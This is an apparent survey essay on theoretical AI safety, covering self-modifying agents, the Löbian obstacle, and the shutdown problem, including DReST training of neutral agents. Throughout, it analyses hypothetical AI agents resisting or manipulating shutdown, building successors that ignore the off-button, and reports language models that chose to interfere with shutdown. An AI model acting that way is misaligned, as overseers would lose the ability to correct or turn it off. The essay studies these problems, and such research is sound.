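Suppose one slot machine pays $1 on 60% of plays and another on 40%. Always playing the worse machine earns an average of 20 cents less per play than always playing the better one. If a player tries both and then mostly plays the one that has paid better, the average loss per play shrinks over time. A regret bound guarantees this kind of improvement in every environment of some class, even though the agent doesn't know at the start which one it is in.

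Löb's theorem is not an obstacle to such a result, because mathematicians prove the bound and the agent never has to prove anything about its own reasoning. If rewriting its own code is just another action whose consequences the agent can learn from, the bound seems to cover that too.

But learning requires being able to recover from mistakes. An agent might have to choose between two doors that lock behind it. In one world, the left door leads to a permanent score of 1 and the right door to a permanent score of 0. In another world, the scores are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in goes left with some probability $p$. Its regret is $1-p$ in the first world and $p$ in the second, so it is at least ½ in one of them, and no amount of intelligence or time afterwards can reduce it. Learning theorists call the bad door a trap, and most regret bounds either assume that there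 are no traps or let the agent start again.

Installing a successor is much like going through such a door, because if the successor has the wrong goals, the original agent may no longer be there to learn from the mistake. So a regret bound makes the Löbian obstacle irrelevant to the agent's reasoning, but the question of which successors to trust remains part of the assumption about traps.

Kosoy has worked on removing the no-traps assumption. In a 2019 paper on delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can occasionally hand a decision to an advisor who avoids traps and has some chance of choosing the best action. Kosoy proved a regret bound for this setup in environments with traps, for finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses. This is an advance, and a sensible model of a cautious AI that asks people for help. But applying it to self-modification requires an advisor who can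 tell a safe successor from an unsafe one, which is the hard version of MIRI's problem when the successor is much cleverer than the advisor.

Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesianism drops a different assumption, realisability, which is implausible for an agent whose environment contains a successor more complicated than any of its hypotheses. In infra-Bayesianism a hypothesis can be a whole set $C$ of probability distributions, which lets an agent know some regularities of the world and stay completely uncommitted about the rest. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case:

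$$\max_\pi \min_{\mu \in C} \mathbb{E}_\mu^\pi[U]$$

Suppose an agent expects a score of 0.6 if it keeps its present code, and knows only that a proposed successor's expected score lies between 0.5 and 0.9. The worst case is 0.5, so it keeps its code. If the range were 0.7 to 0.9, it would switch without predicting any of the successor's moves. This is the sort of abstract trust that MIRI wanted. Infra-Bayesianism provides a way to use a guarantee like the 0.7 minimum, but the agent must first obtain that guarantee.

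In Kosoy and Appel's theory, an agent still endorses its earlier plan after new evidence comes in. An agent that simply plans for the worst case tends to abandon its plans halfway, because evidence can change what the worst case is. Their rule for updating beliefs prevents this by also accounting for what the agent stood to gain if events had gone differently. The result applies to an agent that keeps running the same algorithm.

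A regret bound applies to a particular learning algorithm, so it does not automatically cover an agent that edits its own. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes how such edits could go wrong. It represents an agent by its space of hypotheses, its learning rule, its memory, its reward and its rule for accepting edits. If edits can expand or reshape without limit what the agent can represent, a finite amount of correction may stop generalising. Each edit could look useful by the agent's own measure and still leave it less able to learn from people who correct it. The argument is about learners and involves no proofs or self-referential sentences.

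### Demski's theorems on trust

Demski has stayed closest to MIRI's original question. Few people had pursued it in the meantime, and *Tiling Agents*, LessWrong's list of forum posts on the subject, has none dated between August 2018 and March 2023. After leaving MIRI, Demski identified self-trust as the bottleneck for avoiding harmful self-modification (*Seeking Collaborators*, 2024). *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines trusting another agent as not preferring to modify it when given the chance. The definition also applies to people deciding whether to trust an AI, and to an AI that people want to correct.

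Demski and colleagues consider agents that maximise expected utility and do not need to prove that their actions are safe. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not show that any probabilistic agent tiles. Demski and colleagues offer what they call sketches of such results.

They use updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks for $10. On tails it pays $100, but only to someone who would have handed over the $10 on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, an agent following either of the two standard decision theories keeps its money. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying is worth $\tfrac12(100) - \tfrac12(10) = 45$ dollars on average, so that agent would have a reason to rewrite itself into one that pays. A UDT agent has no such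 reason, because it already does whatever it would have wanted to commit to in advance, which here means paying.

One version of UDT chooses its response to every possible situation at the start. It is easy to show that this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if the world is fair, meaning that results depend on what the agent does and not on how it computes its decisions. In a fair world, for every policy that involves self-modification, there is another that behaves the same way without it. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because no realistic agent could work out all its future decisions at once. MIRI had wanted an agent to trust a successor whose actions it can't predict.

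A more realistic version makes one decision at a time. This agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a button twice, with its memory of the first press erased, and gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other self to press red, it presses red too. An agent like that could gain by rewriting itself, so any theorem has to exclude such cases. The main theorem makes five assumptions:

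- A self-modification changes the agent's response to only one situation, and can't force further modifications.
- Modifying itself is worth the same as pretending to do so and later acting as the modification would have required.
- The agent is certain that its later decisions will follow UDT, though it need not know what they will be.
- The later action that looks best on its own is also the one that fits best with the agent's present choice.
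- The agent expects at least as much from "whatever I work out to be best" as from the best specific action it could name.

Given these, the agent never does better by modifying itself:

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{modify}] \le \max_{a \text{ not a modification}} \mathbb{E}[U \mid a]$$

The second assumption implies that the modification is worth the same as a certain pair of ordinary actions, one now and one later, so it is worth no more than the best available pair. The fifth implies that the agent loses nothing by leaving the second action of the best pair to its later reasoning. The third and fourth imply that its later self will choose that action anyway, so the agent gains nothing from the modification.

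The result depends most on the fifth assumption. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what the move is, and say it almost violates the principle that an agent shouldn't have to predict its successor. It resembles step 2 in the original argument, "whatever $T$ proves is true", because both require the agent to trust reasoning that hasn't happened yet. Löb's theorem makes step 2 impossible for a consistent agent to prove in full, but nobody has shown that a probabilistic agent can't satisfy the new condition. Replacing a proven impossibility with a strong assumption is progress, but someone still has to show that a realistic agent could meet that assumption.

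Logical induction is the natural candidate for such an agent, but Demski and colleagues explain why it doesn't yet fit. UDT relies on the agent's initial beliefs, and a logical inductor's initial beliefs are close to arbitrary. A UDT agent also has to consider all the states of belief it might later be in, but at any given time, a sentence describing the inductor's whole state of belief is far longer than any sentence it has assigned a probability to. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that deals with the second problem, while Demski and colleagues have conjectures about the rest.

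*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to weaken the fifth assumption. If the agent misjudges the value of its later choice by at most $\varepsilon$, then modifying itself can look at most $\varepsilon$ better than leaving itself unchanged. For a limited agent that faces the same kind of decision repeatedly, the average error tends to zero if certain restrictions hold on how its decisions in different situations depend on each other. Alternatively, the agent can commit to trying every combination of actions infinitely often, though more and more rarely.

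The agent never has to try an irreversible modification, because under the second assumption it can test the corresponding behaviour without changing its code. But it has to survive the behaviour, and each combination must keep the same average payoff over time. This brings back the trap problem from Kosoy's programme. An average error that tends to zero also allows occasional large errors, and a single large error in self-modification may be enough to cause permanent harm.

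These theorems have two other limits. First, they show only that an agent doesn't *strictly* prefer to modify itself, so an indifferent agent might still drop a safeguard if it loses nothing by doing so. Second, the modified agent differs from the original in one response, so the theorems don't address the harder problem in *Embedded Agency*. *Tiling Without Omniscience* leaves open the case of a successor with its own separate beliefs.

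### Was the obstacle an artefact of proof?

A common reply to MIRI is that no advanced AI will decide what to do by searching for proofs, since neither people nor neural networks do. If so, Löb's theorem was a problem only for an unrealistic model of an agent. One could also keep the learning algorithm fixed and let an AI become powerful only through what it learns, so it never has to approve a new version of itself. That would help if people could rule out that the trained system contains goal-directed processes with their own reasons to change the algorithm or build something else, but they currently can't.

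The reply is partly right, since Kosoy and Demski show that one can study successors without running into Löb's theorem. But the theorem applies beyond proof, to anything that satisfies the three Löb conditions and allows sentences that refer to themselves. *Löb-Safe Logics* shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent for this reason, including those behind most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy. It also presents two logics that avoid the problem while keeping a defensible account of human-like belief. So the obstacle comes from an idealised picture of self-knowledge that covers more than proof, but an agent can do without that picture.

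With probabilistic trust, small risks add up. If each of a million successive modifications has an independent 99.9999% chance of preserving the agent's goals, the chance that all of them do is about 37%. A commenter on Payor's post suggested shrinking the permitted risk at each step. If the risk is 0.5% at the first step, 0.25% at the second and so on, the total stays below 1% however many steps there are. But the agent then has to be more and more certain of its successors, even as they become harder to understand. Proof appealed to MIRI because its certainty does not decrease as modifications accumulate.

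In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove another limit, which applies to any automated gate, such as a test suite or a second model, that accepts or rejects changes an AI proposes to itself. No gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. Suppose the current program fails some test. A candidate replacement can run the gate on itself, then fail the test if the gate accepts it and pass if the gate rejects it, so the gate is wrong either way. They also rule out a gate that makes random choices and errs at most a third of the time. The paper comes with a version of its main theorems in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

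This result is related to the Löbian obstacle, but it is weaker evidence about real AI than it may sound. Moser and colleagues stress that it is a worst-case result and closely resembles a classical theorem about what programs can decide about other programs. The candidate that causes the problem must be able to run or predict the gate. An agent that accepts only changes it can prove to be improvements never accepts a bad one, but it misses infinitely many good ones. The impossibility disappears if the gate evaluates programs only on what they do within a fixed time limit and considers a fixed number of candidates.

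A more ordinary problem then takes its place. Suppose an AI can do six tasks correctly but slowly, and the gate counts only answers that arrive within the time limit. Its measured score is 0, and its true score, which ignores speed, is 6. The first update makes it fast on one task but breaks another, which raises the measured score to 1 and lowers the true score to 5. After two more such updates, both scores are 3. Each update passed the gate because it raised the measured score, but the AI has lost half its abilities. Moser and colleagues prove that this can happen for any even number of tasks, without self-reference or any attempt to deceive the gate.

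This example seems closer to what could go wrong in practice than Löb's theorem does, because developers already judge changes to AI systems by tests with limited time and scope. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the evaluation with a larger budget, but they leave open how fast the true score could fall if the AI adapts to the schedule of those larger tests. Their remedy also requires evaluators who can still look further than the system they are checking, and Soares and Fallenstein doubted this would be possible once a successor is cleverer than its builder.

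## Does an agent with incomplete preferences solve the shutdown problem?

If nobody can check a smarter successor in advance, people will at least want to be able to turn it off. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues tried to design an agent that would allow this in *Corrigibility* (2015), but could not resolve two counterexamples. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher now at MIT, has since proposed an agent whose preferences are deliberately incomplete, and has helped to train small AI systems to behave roughly like it.

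### Two lists in one paper

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it does at least four things:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the fault.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

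They wanted to remove the motive to deceive, so they rejected simply penalising deception. A penalty gives an agent a reason to look for ways of influencing its programmers that the penalty's definition of "deception" misses. They compared adding such a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

The rest of the paper deals with a smaller problem. The programmers have a utility function $U_N$ for the agent's normal work, which may contain mistakes, and another, $U_S$, that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two so that the agent meets five conditions:

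1. It shuts down if someone presses the shutdown button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. It builds other agents only if those agents obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it maximises $U_N$.

This list no longer requires the agent to repair safety measures, to accept any correction other than shutdown, or to be honest about anything except the button. So MIRI itself began narrowing the problem from corrigibility to shutdown. Soares and colleagues said that they did not expect to fit buttons to real agents, and that they studied the button as a small model of the larger problem.

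### Utility indifference

The obvious way to combine the functions, using $U_N$ if nobody presses the button and $U_S$ if somebody does, gives the agent an incentive to influence whether the button is pressed. If normal work is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 0, the agent gains by keeping people away from the button. If shutting down is worth 20 instead, it gains by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming.

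Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had suggested making the AI not care. He imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turned against people. A clever AI would try to take control of the detonator or the person, unless it was indifferent to the explosion. Soares and colleagues built a version of this for the button:

$$U(a_1,o,a_2)=\begin{cases}U_N(a_1,o,a_2) & \text{if nobody presses}\\ U_S(a_1,o,a_2)+f(a_1) & \text{if somebody presses}\end{cases}$$

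$$f(a_1)=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid \text{no press};a_1]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid \text{press};a_1]$$

Here $a_1$ is the agent's first action, $o$ is what it then observes (including whether anyone has pressed the button), and $a_2$ is its final action. The term $f$ compensates the agent for what it loses if someone presses the button. Each first action is therefore worth the same whether or not the button is pressed, so the agent will not give up any utility to make a press more or less likely. Once someone has pressed the button, $f$ is fixed, so the agent does best by shutting down.

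The trouble shows up when the agent builds something. In one of the paper's examples, it is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose it can write software that ignores the shutdown button, or slightly less efficient software that obeys it:

| Software | $U_N$ if nobody presses | $U_S$ if somebody presses | $f$ | $U$ in either case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the button | 10 | −100 | 110 | 10 |
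| Obeys the button | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

Without $f$, and with a 50% chance of a press, writing software that ignores the button is worth −45 and writing obedient software is worth 4.5, so the agent writes the obedient software. With $f$, it writes the software that ignores the button, because the compensation cancels the penalty of 100. It would cancel a penalty of any size, so the construction fails condition 4.

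It also fails condition 3. Suppose the agent is waiting for a coin toss that is worth 10 to it on heads and nothing on tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the shutdown button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, so the value of the plan, given no press, is 10, and the agent builds the arm. Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news". In the reverse case, which fails condition 2, the agent removes an arm that would press the button on heads. If its programmers tended to shut it down after what it considers good news, it would have a reason to change them.

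Soares and colleagues thought that a better treatment of counterfactuals might fix the coin problem. The building-site problem looked harder, because conditions 4 and 5 conflict. An agent that does exactly what $U_N$ recommends until someone presses the button will not give up any work to keep its machines obedient, and nobody had specified how much work it *should* give up. Armstrong's own version avoided this failure, but its agents acted as if they had false beliefs and took bad gambles. *Utility indifference*, an article on the online reference site Arbital, makes the missing property part of the goal by requiring that the AI want to keep its off-switch even when it can modify itself. *Human Control* (2023) later modelled the agent's decision to obey separately from whether it and its subagents actually shut down, since an obedient agent may already have built disobedient ones.

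The original obstacle was two counterexamples to one construction and an unresolved conflict between two conditions. Nobody had proved the five conditions incompatible, and Soares and colleagues suggested that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation.

### Why useful agents care about the button

Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024) sets three conditions for an agent: it should shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems about why these conditions are hard to meet, and they cover more kinds of agent than MIRI's theorems did.

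In the first theorem, an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Its choice changes only the probability of a press, and not what would happen after a press or without one. There are six premises:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- It thinks at least one step ahead, predicting what it would do next in each case.
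- It doesn't care about tampering with the button as such.
- If it is indifferent between two outcomes, it doesn't mind probability moving from one to the other.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers one outcome to another exactly when it prefers a higher chance of the first and a lower chance of the second.

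Suppose an agent doesn't mind tampering with its shutdown button. If it prefers what it expects to happen when the button isn't pressed to what it expects when it is, it will reliably try to prevent the press. An agent with the opposite preference will try to cause it. For example, an agent that prefers no press might face a 50% chance of one if it leaves the button alone and a 10% chance if it interferes. The two choices differ only in these odds, so the agent will interfere because that makes the outcome it prefers more likely.

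An agent with no preference either way would escape this result. The second theorem makes that unlikely by adding a premise called Completeness, under which the agent either prefers one of any two options or is exactly indifferent between them. A slight improvement to either option turns exact indifference into a preference. Thornley considers an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts before it shuts down, either early or late. That makes six short histories and six long ones, or 36 pairs of one short and one long. If the agent always prefers more facts among histories of the same length, it can be indifferent in at most 6 of those pairs. It must have a preference in at least 30, so it will often have a reason to interfere with the button.

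The third theorem concerns agents that must give something up to interfere with their shutdown. Suppose an agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and doesn't care whether it stays on for an extra day in which it discovers nothing. By transitivity, it prefers discovering nothing today and 101 facts tomorrow to discovering 50 today and then shutting down, so it would give up all of today's facts to stay on. More patient agents would give up more, and patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

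Another option is to train the agent to dislike tampering, so that a premise of the first theorem no longer holds. Thornley doubts that this is reliable. The agent might learn to avoid only the methods of tampering that its trainers thought of, or it might tamper despite its dislike when it sees an unusually large opportunity. He therefore considers dropping Completeness.

### Preferences only between equal lengths

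Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is a whole history of the agent and its surroundings up to shutdown, and its length is the time until shutdown. Such an agent prefers 5 facts in an hour to 4 in an hour, and 5 in a day to 4 in a day, but it has no preference between any one-hour trajectory and any one-day trajectory.

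The agent has no preference between 5 facts in an hour and 5 in a day, and still has none if the day yields 50. This is a preferential gap, which differs from indifference because improving one option doesn't create a preference. An agent with such gaps has incomplete preferences. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers A to B if it reliably chooses A, and lacks a preference if it sometimes chooses A and sometimes B.

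An agent that chose at random between allowing and resisting shutdown would be dangerous. But Thornley argues that in the real world, a competent agent is never certain how long it will run. Each of its actions leaves some chance of every run length, so it always chooses between gambles over the same set of lengths. He therefore needs a principle that connects a lack of preference between lengths to behaviour in such gambles. Under the one he proposes, Neutrality, an agent with no preference between lengths will not give up anything to make one more likely than another. He illustrates this with an ice-cream shop that gives away a flavour chosen by spinning a wheel. Customers with no preference between the flavours will not pay a dollar to bias the wheel.

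Suppose an agent cares only about paperclips and can allow or resist a shutdown:

| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each length of time it might run before shutdown. Allowing shutdown yields more paperclips whether the shutdown comes early (1 against 0) or late (3 against 2), because resisting uses up resources that would have made a paperclip. So the neutral agent allows the shutdown, even though it has the wrong goal.

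Sometimes one option is better for an early shutdown and another for a late one, as with an investment that pays off slowly. With a few more assumptions, Thornley derives a rule for these cases. Let $u_l(a)$ be the expected utility of action $a$ if shutdown comes after length $l$. An ordinary maximiser and a neutral agent then maximise different sums:

$$\text{maximiser:}\ \sum_l P(l\mid a)\,u_l(a) \qquad\qquad \text{neutral agent:}\ \sum_l u_l(a)$$

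The neutral agent ignores the probability of each length. It behaves like people who are certain that they can't affect when they will die. They would still save money and avoid injuries, but they wouldn't try to live longer. The agent can have accurate beliefs about its power to avoid shutdown, because its preferences make those beliefs irrelevant. Its trainers can scale the utilities to make early shutdowns count for more or less, whereas an agent with Armstrong's utility function always acts as if nobody will press the button.

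Thornley gives up the Completeness premise, but only between different lengths. This matters for the argument that an agent with irregular preferences will lose money by going in circles, like Yudkowsky's taxi passenger. A neutral agent that follows the rule above has complete preferences over all the gambles it should meet after release, so nobody would be able to exploit the gaps there. Whether such arguments apply to advanced agents at all is a wider dispute. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) arrives at incomplete preferences differently, through a robot that tries to satisfy a person's preferences and learns from a single message both which actions the person prefers and whether the person wants to shut it down. This approach is closer to off-switch games, in which a machine treats an attempt to turn it off as information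 about what people want.

### Training neutral agents

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward scheme called DReST, for "Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories". The agent goes through the same small environment many times, and earns less for a length the more often it has already chosen it. On run $i$, a coin of value $c$ earns

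$$\lambda^{\,n-\frac{i-1}{k}}\cdot\frac{c}{m}$$

where $n$ is the number of earlier runs of the same length, $k$ is the number of lengths available, $m$ is the most the agent could have collected at that length, and $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent has chosen the short one twice. On the third run, the multiplier is 0.9 for another short run and about 1.11 for a long one. Dividing by $m$ means that a large haul from a long run earns no more than a small haul from a short run, if each is the best possible for its length.

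The first experiments used simple agents that learned a table of actions. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, moved on to neural networks. They used two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, to train agents that collect coins on a small grid before they shut down, and that can delay the shutdown by stepping on a particular square. They also fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 multiple-choice questions. In one question, the model is writing a policy memo and can finish at the default time or request more time, with a better or worse result in each case.

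They measured neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 0 if it always makes the same choice and 1 if it splits evenly between two. Usefulness is roughly the share of the available reward that it collects for the length it has chosen. All of these results come from tasks the systems had not trained on:

| System | Neutrality without DReST | Neutrality with DReST | Usefulness without DReST | Usefulness with DReST |
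|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid agent, PPO | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Grid agent, A2C | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Cullen and colleagues were surprised that the grid agents became more useful. They suspect that choosing randomly kept the agents from overfitting to the training grids.

The more important test was whether the language models would then refuse to accept lower scores in order to delay shutdown, which they had not been trained to do. In one question, the model is drafting a mayor's speech. There is a 60% chance of an early shutdown, with a score of 4, and a 40% chance of a late one, with a score of 9. The model can cut the chance of an early shutdown to 30%, but the effort lowers both scores by a point. Interfering raises the expected score from 6 to 6.5, yet a neutral agent wouldn't interfere.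 DReST reduced the average probability of interfering from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. Before training, interfering was the more likely answer for both models on more than half of the questions. Afterwards, this was true on 0.6% of questions for Qwen and none for Llama. In an earlier version of the experiment, which used a smaller Llama model and let it influence a human overseer, the rate fell from 91% to 47%.

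The models were not trained on gambles, so this is real evidence for the step from same-length preferences to Neutrality. But Neutrality means *never* sacrificing anything to change the length, and by Thornley's behavioural definition, a model that interferes with the shutdown 30% of the time has no preference for not interfering. The questions also gave every probability and score, whereas a real agent would have to work out which actions delay shutdown.

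On the control questions, Qwen behaved roughly as the theory predicts and favoured interfering when this improved the score at every length. Llama became reluctant to interfere even in those cases, which is less encouraging. It may have learned something closer to "leave the shutdown time alone", the sort of learned aversion that Thornley thought might not hold up.

### What became of the two counterexamples

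A weaker form of managing the news remains. In Thornley's version, a coin toss decides between two situations. In the first, the agent earns nothing more and shuts down late. In the second, it will probably shut down early, but will earn $3 more if it doesn't. Before the toss, it can build a robot that resists its shutdown in the second situation only. If the agent shuts down early, its total is $2 with or without the robot. But the robot makes it more likely that a late shutdown is one where the agent earns the extra $3, which raises the expected total for a late shutdown from $2.50 to about $3.33. A neutral agent therefore builds the robot if it is free. If the agent gives early and late shutdown equal weight, it would pay up to about 41 cents.

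Thornley replies that this works only if the agent can bind itself in advance, which will usually require giving something up. After the toss, the same agent would not give anything up to resist. That keeps it safe at that point, but it also means that before the toss, the agent wants its later self to do something it won't do. By Demski and colleagues' definition of trust, a neutral agent does not always trust its future self. If it could rewrite its code without giving up much, it would sometimes have a reason to remove the disposition that makes it safe. The shutdown problem is therefore connected to reflective stability, which the experiments did not test.

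Incomplete preferences leave the successor problem almost unchanged. In the building site example, suppose software that ignores the button is worth 10 no matter when the shutdown comes, and software that obeys it is worth 9. A neutral agent prefers the first for every possible shutdown time, so it writes the software that ignores the button. Only a separate preference for obedient machines, strong enough to outweigh the difference, would stop it.

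Thornley answers that the easiest way for an AI to make another capable agent is to copy itself, and a perfect copy will also be neutral. To make a capable agent that isn't neutral, it would probably have to run a training process, which people could watch for, and it would then face an alignment problem of its own. This is a good reason to expect fewer disobedient successors, but it depends on what is currently easy to do. Cullen and colleagues' own experiment suggests that making a non-neutral agent may not be hard, since one pass through 2,048 questions was enough to make a small language model nearly neutral, and another short round of training might undo that. MIRI's fourth condition required the agent itself to care whether its successors obey, whereas Thornley's proposal relies on the difficulty of building other agents and on people watching for attempts.

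### When resisting costs nothing

The proposal now depends mainly on the assumption that resisting shutdown always leaves the agent worse off at some trajectory length and never better off at any. Thornley thinks this is nearly always true, because resistance uses time and computing power that the agent could have put towards its goals. He discusses two kinds of exception.

The first way an agent might prevent shutdown is by accident. A paperclip-making agent might build its factory on top of its only off-switch because that is the most convenient site. It isn't trying to prevent shutdown, so several off-switches in different places should be enough.

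The second exception, which is more awkward, arises if an agent would take surviving an attempted shutdown as evidence of its own power. In the paperclip example, it might then expect 10 paperclips from resisting and shutting down late, instead of 2. Resisting would be worse if shutdown comes early and better if it comes late, and a neutral agent that weighs the lengths equally would resist. Thornley answers that surviving after only a feeble effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would resist feebly and almost certainly fail. He also thinks people can make resistance less attractive, for example by training in even a weak dislike of it. These replies seem plausible for an agent that is still unsure of its position, but they are predictions about its beliefs, not consequences of the theorem.

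The assumption is also less likely to hold for more capable agents for other reasons. They may find ways of resisting that take fewer resources, and they will be better at training other models. They will also go through more training themselves. The grid agents that learned from an ordinary reward ended up with a neutrality of 0.00, so later training that rewards only success could make an agent's preferences complete again. Cullen and colleagues suggest that companies use DReST in the environments they would train in anyway. They also acknowledge that making these preferences robust might be as hard as aligning the agent, in which case the preferences would be no use as a failsafe. Thornley expects it to be easier, since trainers can readily observe how long an agent runs and the rule is simple, but nobody has yet compared the difficulty of the two.

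### How the problem shrank

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad narrows the target further, to whether people could turn off an AI that was about to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent. His agent has to obey shutdown requests, and refrain from preventing them, only in those circumstances. He treats MIRI's broad list as the original shutdown problem and doesn't discuss the five narrower conditions in the same MIRI paper, which makes the later versions look like a sharper break with MIRI than they are.

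| Requirement | Soares and colleagues, corrigible agent | Soares and colleagues, shutdown button | Thornley | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuts down when asked | Yes, and preferably helps | Yes | Yes | Only where its actions would cause existential catastrophe |
| Accepts other changes to itself | Yes | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| Does not prevent the request | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only where its actions would cause existential catastrophe |
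| Does not cause the request | Only as part of not manipulating people | Yes | Yes | Dropped |
| Does not deceive or manipulate people | Yes | Only about the button | Only about the button | Only to prevent requests in a catastrophe |
| Repairs safety measures or reports faults | Yes | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| Makes sure its successors obey | Yes | Yes | Dropped | Dropped |
| Otherwise does its job | Not listed | Maximises $U_N$ | Competently | Competently |

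Thorstad drops the rule against deliberately causing shutdown, because he sees nothing wrong with a dangerous agent encouraging people to turn it off. The requirement on successors matters most for the comparison with MIRI. Soares and colleagues kept it when they simplified corrigibility to a shutdown button, and found it the hardest to meet. Thornley notes in a footnote that his requirements differ here, and returns to successors only as an objection to his later proposal.

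### Do the theorems show that shutdown is difficult?

Thorstad first argues that, without further premises, neither the informal case for difficulty nor the theorems show that his version of the problem is hard. Staying switched on helps with many goals, but an agent can have several at once. If one of them is human welfare and the agent's actions are about to cause a catastrophe, staying on may not serve its goals overall.

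Thorstad makes a related point about Thornley's first theorem, which describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to shut down. Being asked can change what an agent does, just as Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. An urgent request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would be disastrous, and an agent that cares about people's wishes may also object to defying the request in itself. That objection would violate Thornley's premise that the agent doesn't care about tampering as such. Thorstad argues that the theorem leads to catastrophe only if we also assume that the agent is badly mistaken about what people want or hardly cares.

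Thorstad also examines a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar that agents in unfamiliar situations will probably avoid shutdown. The theorem assumes that an agent is equally likely to have learned any of the goals that fit its training. He finds this implausible because a model that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one. He considers the existing shutdown experiments on language models too limited to support the same conclusion.

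Thorstad is right that the theorems don't show how often real agents will resist. Thornley's first theorem assumes that an agent has a certain preference, and the others make such preferences likely only for agents with complete preferences. But Thorstad's alternative relies on the agent having learned fairly well to care about people, and MIRI wanted the off-switch for cases where that had gone wrong. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that learns from evidence how to maximise people's "internal satisfaction". It would test whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would resist its horrified programmers because their protests don't change how it was told to interpret the evidence. The restriction to catastrophes is also hard to use in a design. Unless the designers can tell in advance which circumstances would lead to a catastrophe, they need an agent that shuts down in ordinary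 circumstances too.

### What neutrality costs

Thorstad's second argument is that neutral agents perform badly. Suppose an agent on a grid has two steps before shutdown and can press a button to gain three more, enough to collect every coin. An ordinary agent presses it. A DReST agent presses it only half the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring. Thorstad compares this to the bad argument that you shouldn't pay taxes because, whether or not you go to prison, you'll be better off having kept the money.

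Thornley had anticipated the comparison. The tax argument is bad because people prefer staying out of prison, and a neutral agent has no corresponding preference for a longer run. That clears the agent of irrationality, but its user may still care a great deal. In one of Thornley's own examples, an agent that wants to increase its user's bank balance can either work or steal:

| | Money if it shuts down early | Money if it shuts down late | Chance of early shutdown | Expected money |
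|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | $1 | $101 | 1% | $100 |
| Steal | $2 | $102 | 99% | $3 |

Stealing is a dollar better at each length, so the neutral agent steals, at an expected loss to its user of $97. Cullen and colleagues' usefulness scores don't capture this kind of loss because they measure performance only relative to the length the agent has chosen. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to measure unconditional performance. The loss should be small where an agent can't affect when it shuts down, and large where doing the job well includes keeping people's permission to continue.

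Thornley answers that people can switch the agent off after the theft and retrain it to dislike stealing. On this view, developers have to get only one simple property right the first time and can then correct everything else by trial and error. That would provide a good deal of safety if people notice the mistakes, the mistakes are reversible, and the agent has left nothing running that ignores the switch. Thornley's three conditions do not guarantee that last requirement, which MIRI's fourth condition was meant to guarantee.

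## Do off-switch games, ranked safety goals or behavioural tests capture corrigibility?

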